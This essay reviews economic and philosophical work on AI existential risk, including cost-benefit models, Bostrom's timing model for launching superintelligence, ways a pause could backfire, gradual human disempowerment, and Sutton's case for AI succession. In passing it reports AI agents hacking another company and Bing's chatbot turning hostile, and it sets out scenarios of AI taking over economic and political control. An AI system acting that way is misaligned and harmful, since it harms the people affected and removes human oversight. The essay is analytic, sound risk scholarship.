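The figure of 0.1 points is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With their other assumptions unchanged, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower each American's risk of death by only about 0.005 points, less than a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley expect, so the spending would fail the cost-benefit test. Their package covers more dangers than his, but most of the gap comes from different guesses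 about what money can achieve.

Most of the $400 billion is for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI, so the total is weak evidence about whether the AI spending is worthwhile. Under the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a low bar for work that receives less than $100 million a year worldwide, by the paper's figure.

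### Why people who care about the far future might ask for no more

Shulman and Thornley share longtermists' concern for the far future but think longtermists should ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to leave risky fields, build sealed colonies whose residents could restart civilization, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these projects, and voters would remove it. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay little more for protection than it is worth to them, and US agencies have had to use this method for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

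They also argue that longtermists would lose little by this restraint. The best measures against extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. If safer laboratories halve the first probability, the total risk falls by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second probability, the same laboratory improvements reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point. A few measures, such as refuges for survivors, would do little for people alive today. Longtermists can try to persuade other citizens to value these measures, and an average contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65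 billion a year.

Because of the same diminishing returns, Shulman and Thornley's package could be worth its total cost even if much of it is wasteful. If the first $100 billion lowered the risk by 0.08 percentage points and the other $300 billion lowered it by 0.02, the whole package would still be worth $646 billion. But the last $300 billion would produce only about $129 billion of benefit, so the government should not spend it. Shulman and Thornley say that a government should fund the measures that pass a cost-benefit test, which means testing each one. They test the pandemic measures separately, at a cost of less than $32 billion a year, and find them worthwhile if they lower the yearly chance of a pandemic as damaging as Covid-19 by 0.2 points. But that result is also an average over several measures. This objection matters much less for a new field with a tiny budget than for a plan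 to spend hundreds of billions.

The claim that longtermists would lose little by relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis is less convincing for a long pause in AI development. Safety research is cheap and benefits both present and future people, but a long pause that delays cures can fail a cost-benefit test that counts only present people and still be worthwhile if future people count too.

### How much risk growth is worth

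In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In one example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. In the US today, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption, because people value it at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

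The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life then rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction, which people with these preferences should accept. If γ is 2, doubling today's income provides half of all the well-being that further income could ever add. The value of a year of life reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent, so people should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk of extinction over that time. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, they should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2, because the threshold for stopping falls to 5 (10 divided by 2) and a year of life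 is already worth 6.

In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
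| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because there is a limit to how much good wealth can do. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income, and people can weigh years gained directly against years lost to extinction. The case for taking risks with AI therefore depends more on its potential medical benefits than on the wealth it could create. But Jones assumes that AI will halve the death rate, and narrower, safer systems might provide many of the same cures. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten, though he acknowledges that many people would find the first worse. He leaves out the possibility that waiting could make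 AI safer.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with a future in which AI takes over economic decisions and growth accelerates. In that future, extinction may follow immediately because the AI has the wrong goals, or later because its goals no longer fit new circumstances and nobody can correct them. The risk worth accepting depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If growth reaches 30 percent a year and society discounts future well-being at 3 percent, a γ of 1 (logarithmic utility) justifies accepting up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. With a γ of 2, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is about 1 in 100,000.

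The second limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's for the same γ, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of well-being. Their figures are consistent with a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With γ at 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's estimate of 6. If people valued safety that highly, hardly anyone would drive. With logarithmic utility, the same starting point makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, which is much more plausible. The logarithmic results therefore deserve more trust, although Growiec and Prettner treat them as the less realistic case.

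Even in the logarithmic case, Growiec and Prettner find that society should permanently give up 87.5 percent of its consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The share is so high because consumption in their model grows eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice amounts to reaching each level of consumption about seven years later. Living on an eighth of today's income at the start would still be terrible, and no proposal on offer would remove the whole risk at any price. The figure is therefore useful as a measure of how much is at stake if AI brings explosive growth, but not as a budget.

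### When growth lowers the risk

Models like Jones's assume that society is safe if it rejects AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that this is false if dangerous technologies already exist. A world that stopped developing new technology today would still have nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never fell, a catastrophe would eventually happen, however small that risk was.

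Growth can lower the total risk by speeding up protective inventions and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. Thorstad criticised the second claim as it appeared in Aschenbrenner's earlier work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth may raise the risk in each dangerous year but leave fewer such years. Suppose humanity faces a hazard of 0.2 percent a year and needs a century of progress to become safe. The chance of catastrophe in that time is about 18 percent. If progress is twice as fast and the yearly hazard stays the same, the chance falls to 9.5 percent. If the faster pace also doubles the hazard, the chance stays at about 18 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster development increases both consumption and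 the chance of survival.

A newsletter post, *AI acceleration*, presents Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft paper under the heading that faster may be safer. This may well be right for technology as a whole, but their claim is about an acceleration that affects all sectors alike. They also allow that speeding up can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds to the danger. A race to build superintelligence could meet both conditions. It would advance one dangerous technology ahead of the research meant to control it, and much of the danger would be step hazard, which a faster pace does not remove. Their argument is compatible with slowing AI while work on vaccines and alignment continues at full speed, since the world would still be moving towards safety.

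## Bostrom's model of when waiting costs more lives than it saves

Slowing AI may make it safer, but during the delay people will die of age and disease whom superintelligence might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate when those deaths outweigh the added safety. In the earlier work that led to maxipok, he found that even a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile, because he counted everyone who might ever live. The new paper takes the person-affecting view and counts only people alive today, which makes long delays worthwhile much less often.

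### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, while opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will eventually kill them without it, and a successful operation would give them many more healthy years. It may be worth waiting for a better surgeon, but not for so long that the disease kills the patient first. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will eventually die too.

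The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Each person alive today will die, but humanity has no fatal disease, because new people keep replacing those who die. This difference disappears if only existing people count.

Bostrom's first calculation allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

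(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 percent.

These limits apply only if the alternative is never to launch. A patient willing to accept a 90 percent risk today might still be foolish to do so if the risk will fall to 20 percent in a few years.

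### How long to wait

Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability P, and that safety research lowers this risk by a fraction k each year. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400, so people who survive the launch can expect to live another 1/m1 = 1,400 years.

Now consider waiting one more year. A fraction m0 of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of living another 1/m1 years. In return, the risk at launch falls by kP, which is worth kP/m1 years to each person, and everyone gets about one more year of ordinary life before taking the gamble. The cost of waiting equals the benefit when

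m0(1 − P)/m1 = kP/m1 + 1.

Multiplying by m1 and solving for P gives the launch threshold:

P* = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0).

People should wait until the risk falls to P*, then launch. If k is 0.10, P* is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent falls to that level in ln(0.50/0.194)/0.10 years, or about nine and a half years.

Bostrom's appendix expresses the same result as a formula for the waiting time. He treats a 10 percent yearly fall as a continuous rate of 0.105, so the threshold is 18.6 percent and the wait is 9.4 years, as in his table. In the model, waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. The table below pairs some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the thresholds from the formula.

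| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The paper's table lists a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year. This looks like an error, because the formula gives about 31 years.

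Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If research removes 90 percent of the risk each year, the danger is nearly gone in under two years. If it removes 1 percent a year, the deaths during a delay outweigh the gain in safety, so there is little reason to wait. The longest waits come in between. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the maximum is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8 percent a year. An early launch is fairly safe after fast progress but very risky after slow progress, a difference the table of waits doesn't show.

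The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait, because it gives everyone the same death rate at every age. It turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or 200 million deaths among 8 billion people. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. With this lower rate in the formula, the threshold falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but it would probably still be closer to 20 years than to 9. Even at the current death rate, nearly 600 million people would die in 9.4 years.

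### Impatience, better lives and fear of death

The calculation so far gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate ρ, which changes the threshold to

P* = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0 + ρ).

With ρ at 3 percent and the risk falling by 10 percent a year, the threshold drops to 15 percent, and the wait when the risk starts at 50 percent grows to 11.3 years. Discounting matters much more when safety research achieves little. With no progress, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent, so people facing a 50 percent risk should never launch. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on giving full weight to years of life many centuries away.

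Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after launch is twice as good and the discount rate is still 3 percent, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if life is ten times as good, it falls to 4.1. Further improvement shortens the wait only slightly, because people who die in a failed launch get none of the benefit. Even an infinitely good future would justify waiting about 3.6 years in this example. When the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

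Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. To reflect this, Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. If life after launch is twice as good, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is still about 21 percent. The curve seems to understate how averse people are to such gambles. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death and a 60 percent chance of a life worth twice as many discounted years, which most people would probably refuse too.

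### Why the pause should come late

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before it is technically possible and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 percent for the year after that. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year from then on. The first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk, about as much as six years at a steady 10 percent.

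Suppose superintelligence is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then. If a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause is about nine months. If it would carry a 50 percent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is still about 20 percent. The pauses in Bostrom's results are often exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because that is when he assumes progress slows. His scenarios support pausing while safety research is going unusually well, but they give no evidence of how long that will last.

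He also asks what happens if people can speed up the earlier stage. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50 percent, it would be best to skip the five years of development and still pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26 percent instead of 20, but the benefits would arrive five years sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, the only downside of hurrying is the lost years of safety research. In practice, hurrying could also make developers careless or start a race in which nobody can pause at the end.

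The advice also rests on the doubtful assumption that a finished system does no harm until someone deploys it. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked another company in the summer of 2026 did so from inside OpenAI, and a far more capable system could do much worse during tests. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once such systems are close, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. He treats this as a reason for a shorter pause, since it raises the death rate while people wait, but it is also a reason to be careful about reaching that stage quickly.

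Tests could help decide how long the pause should be. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even these weak tests are useful. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the risk rises from 15.4 percent to 16.9 percent. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

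A late pause is difficult to time. Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, because reaching too early hurts and reaching too late misses it. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to time the pause. A company might also be unable to pause for long enough. Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which might cover the first 3.6 months of his safety windfall but not the full 1.3 years.

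### How a pause can backfire

The models assume that someone can simply choose the launch date. In reality, a government or company would have to bring about the delay, and the attempt could itself do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. If nobody heeds campaigners' calls for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop taking their warnings seriously. The campaign could also turn some supporters violent, or lead AI companies to unite against it and push safety researchers aside.

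A pause could also drive development underground, or to countries and companies that take less care. An exemption for national security could push development into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and a greater danger of a coup. Calls for a pause might convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race. Under a treaty, some countries might cheat in secret, and others might start a conflict over suspected cheating.

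A pause that holds could also cause trouble. Badly designed rules could give researchers more paperwork without making anything safer. An economic slump could leave people fighting over what remains. People would spend longer exposed to the dangers of existing AI, and to other threats that better AI might have reduced. If chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. A system strong enough to enforce the pause could gradually become tyrannical.

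Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. In the simple model this can't happen while safety keeps improving, because the threshold stays the same and the risk eventually falls to it. But people who can choose when to end the pause may keep putting it off, even if they always intend to end it soon. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may also have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant authority might have no competitor.

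Many of these are ways a pause could fail, and supporters can reply that they want one that works. For example, a pause that also stopped progress in chips and algorithms would not lead to a sudden leap. The possible failures are a good reason to design a pause carefully. But they could leave the world worse off than no pause at all, so supporters still have to say how likely theirs is to work. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list doesn't answer that question. He also mentions that even a failed campaign might do some good by increasing funding for safety research.

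### What if superintelligence cures less

The result depends on how much longer people would live, but only up to a point. If they lived for a million years after launch instead of 1,400, the threshold in the 10 percent example would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 6.4 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 percent would double to about 19.5 years. The 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, as critics say, but a much larger one would barely change the timing. The timing depends more on whether superintelligence can stop ageing or only treat some diseases better.

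Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, when the risk would be very low. He models such medicine as a fall in the death rate once superintelligence is possible. In the five-year scenario above, with a starting risk of 50 percent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, so his main results in effect treat its probability as zero. As with Jones's estimates, the case for hurrying is weaker if narrower AI can provide many of the same cures.

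The model also leaves out survival in a terrible future. In the model, a launch either kills everyone or gives them long lives at least as good as today's. Under an irreversible tyranny, people might live for centuries in conditions worse than an early death, and adding that outcome would lower the acceptable risk.

### Killing most people or risking everyone

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of disaster can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader of the paper objected that this makes the calculation look monstrous, because a 97 percent chance that everyone dies then has the same value as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the second option. But the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the second leaves survivors who could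 rebuild.

Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The killing would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, and many people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

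This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he recommends a massacre. But he values lives the same way in the later models, where the best launch dates still carry very high risks. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date in the simple timing model is less than nine years away, with a 32 percent chance that everyone dies. Waiting several more decades would make the launch far safer, but in the model most people now alive would die before they could benefit.

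### Leaving out future generations

An earlier timing model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, asks how to maximise the chance that humanity survives. The cost of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first, not the number of people who die of old age. The threshold has nearly the same form:

P* = h/(k + h),

where h is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If h is 0.1 percent and the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the risk reaches about 1 percent. Getting there from 50 percent takes nearly 40 years. In Bostrom's model the threshold is 18.6 percent with the same rate of safety progress, so nearly all of the difference comes from whose deaths count as the cost of waiting.

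Binder's model also shows why a government might launch too soon. If a government thinks its own country has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, it will accept a risk of about 9 percent from AI. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8 percent could then lead it to launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1 percent. Sharing the technique could therefore raise the total danger.

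The best time to launch can be much later even if people value future generations less than themselves. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4 in Bostrom's 50 percent example, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 18.6. A modest sacrifice can reduce the risk this much because the expected benefit to people alive today changes slowly around the date that is best for them.

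In the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the person-affecting view is not one he would "all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out its consequences separately. He had also planned to analyse which timing minimises existential risk, but left that for later work that he says may never appear. He has also pointed out that voters and governments spend far more on people alive now than on distant generations. They do, but people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to whether there are any.

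### Who agrees to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this defence too convenient. He calls the paper's limit to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed without taking responsibility for it. He also doubts that the model captures what existing people want. He expects that most of them, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would be baffled rather than name a figure like 20 percent. Bostrom's paper says that its analysis supports no particular policy, but readers are likely to remember the surgery comparison and the slogan, which both favour moving quickly, better than the disclaimer.

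Haggstrom mainly objects that the paper does not discuss consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answers a similar objection by saying that a patient may want an analysis of the risks before deciding, and that one can provide it without settling who should decide. He also expects that the actual decision won't come from an ideal or fully legitimate process.

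The best launch date would differ from person to person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. Under his formula, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone with a 5 percent yearly chance of dying should want to launch once the risk is down to 32 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. If a longer life is all they stand to gain, they should want to wait for as long as they stay that healthy and the launch keeps getting safer.

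## The dispute over which changes count as catastrophes

Bostrom's timing model doesn't include a future in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but gradually stop deciding what happens. This could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody were killed. But not everyone agrees that it would be a loss. Some people think later generations were always going to hold values we would dislike, and a few would be proud to see AI take over from humans.

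### Why economies and states have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without human participation. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But companies and governments also need people's work, taxes and cooperation every day, which limits how badly they can treat people. This second protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

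In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them get because someone needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, most of that money will go elsewhere. A company that insists on human judgment may lose to one that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers. Young people will also have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI may soon do, so human skills could decline before AI can fully replace them.

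Rulers have provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue a "rentier state". Its government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and depends much less on ordinary citizens. AI could put every government in this position. It could also replace the police and soldiers who sometimes refuse orders, and help rulers stop protests before they grow. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, unlike a fully automated state.

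Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas need people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers' communities usually died out with them. That safeguard disappears if AI systems write, select and pass on most ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and they became training data for later models. A few lines of text can now draw similar behaviour from other companies' systems.

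These changes can also reinforce one another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages. People can then afford to live, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose power to AI but doesn't estimate how likely they are to lose it completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful, at least in democracies, where people who lose their jobs could still elect a government that slows automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing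 wealth to influence politics and public opinion against such a move, and they expect countries that slow automation to fall behind those that don't. The outcome depends on whether voters react while governments still need them, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### Comfortable but powerless

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer through shares or state payments, but their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations that no human understands. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment could be nearly free while food and housing become unaffordable, and in the worst case people die out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, estimates a 50 percent chance that humanity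 gradually cedes control in a way that leads to its extinction. His estimate is far above the survey medians for all AI causes together.

The absolute case is plainly a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think the relative case is one too, because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards its own ends even if living standards never fell. People today have a great deal of power together, because no government can function if enough of them stop cooperating. One might object that most people have almost no influence over the economy or the state individually and don't think of their lives as catastrophes, but without that collective power, their comfort would depend on the goodwill of whoever, or whatever, ran the automated systems. Owning shares might not protect them for long either, just as England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting the industrial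 revolution in a strong position.

Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue heavily to support human work. They could also track warning signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes or how hard new laws are for people to understand. Kulveit and colleagues admit that such limits sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and that companies have more reason to evade the rules when the sacrifice is larger. If only some countries adopt the limits, the richest economies may be those whose people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

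### Hanson on fear of the future

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI is what people really fear. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, that over the last 100,000 years they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that technological and economic change will probably speed up more than 50-fold in the next century or so. If all three assumptions are true, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even if nobody builds advanced AI. At 50 times today's pace, two years would bring as much change as a century does now. These descendants would be more powerful than we are, and some of us might live to see them. Nearly all of us would if medicine extended lives as far as Bostrom imagines.

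Anyone who fears AI's values but accepts strange values in future humans has to explain the difference. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023) suggests that it comes partly from prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly from a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, part of his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. People who fear AI think that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to create a future with almost no value. Hanson rejects both claims. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, he argues that AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect and that future humans will be less like us. He concludes that the extra fear of AI is arbitrary favouritism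 towards our own group.

Developers train today's systems largely on human writing, which gives the first part some support. The second part came up in a debate between Hanson and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, described in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace argued that people change their minds about means but keep core values, such as wanting to experience happiness. She said an AI could value anything, whereas humans are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how widely human values can vary.

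Hanson is right that human values have varied widely, but all of that variety came from creatures who feel pain, need company and raise children. Values also changed as parents taught their children, who kept some of what they learned, rejected the rest and had to live with the result. An AI designed to win customers or wars might share none of this, so its range of possible values seems much wider. Fear of being killed is also different from fear of strange values. Someone who doesn't care what people believe in the year 3000 can still object to being killed by a machine in 2035. Hanson's argument is more persuasive against fears of gradual disempowerment, where nobody needs to be killed and much of what people fear is that the future will belong to someone else.

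### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, goes further than Hanson. In *The future of AI* (2026), he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues in four steps that humans will hand over to AI or to people enhanced by it. First, humanity has no single authority or shared view that could decide how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

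Richard Sutton sees AI as a continuation of human history. In a talk covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he said that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so they shouldn't think of AI as "a new and alien thing". On this view, advanced AI would be one of humanity's greatest achievements, and people who tried to keep it subordinate forever would be like parents who refused to let their children grow up.

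Even if all four steps are correct, they show at most that succession will happen, not that it will be good. Death is inevitable, but people still try to postpone it and care how it happens. The first step is also open to doubt, because governments have restrained some dangerous technologies without a world authority, and slowing AI might require agreement from only the few countries and companies that can build the most advanced systems.

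Succession could also be worthless if the successors felt nothing, because nobody would be there to benefit from what they built. Bostrom has called such a productive economy of unfeeling machines a "Disneyland with no children". Competition rewards productive machines whether or not they feel anything, and nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI has experiences. Sutton's pride in the successors might be justified if they had rich and happy lives, but he would need some reason to expect this.

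If AI successors had good lives, the impersonal view might count them as it counts future humans. A society of a trillion happy machines could then be better than one of 10 billion happy people. This reverses the result from Bostrom's timing model, where counting future lives gave people a reason to wait longer. On the person-affecting view, AI successors who exist only because someone chose to build them add nothing to the case for building them, so what happens to the people they replace matters much more.

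Those people may also refuse. Sutton's argument from the history of the universe has no obvious place for their consent, which Haggstrom also found missing from Bostrom's surgery comparison. If a company's AI takes away people's jobs, votes or lives, the people affected have a strong claim to be asked first. Their claim over what their great-grandchildren will believe is weaker, because generations have always changed their beliefs without their ancestors' permission.

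Sutton's political argument is stronger. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he thinks cooperation between many independent actors is the source of all that is good in the world, and that many demands for AI safety are really demands for central control. A central authority might abuse its power or burden everyone with pointless rules. People can take this warning seriously without wanting AI to replace them.

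### A generation that controls all the later ones

If a change in values can be a catastrophe, preventing it means controlling what later generations value. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is right to be wary of such control, although he doesn't accept that every fear of an uncontrolled AI is prejudice. In the same series he discusses *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Lewis thought this would really be the power of a few people over everyone who came after them, even though it would look like humanity's final victory over nature.

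If European rulers in 1700 had had obedient superintelligent AI and used it to preserve their values forever, slavery might still be legal and women might still have no vote. Most people today are glad nobody could do this. We have no good reason to think our generation is the first with nothing left to learn. Perfect alignment would only make this kind of control more reliable.

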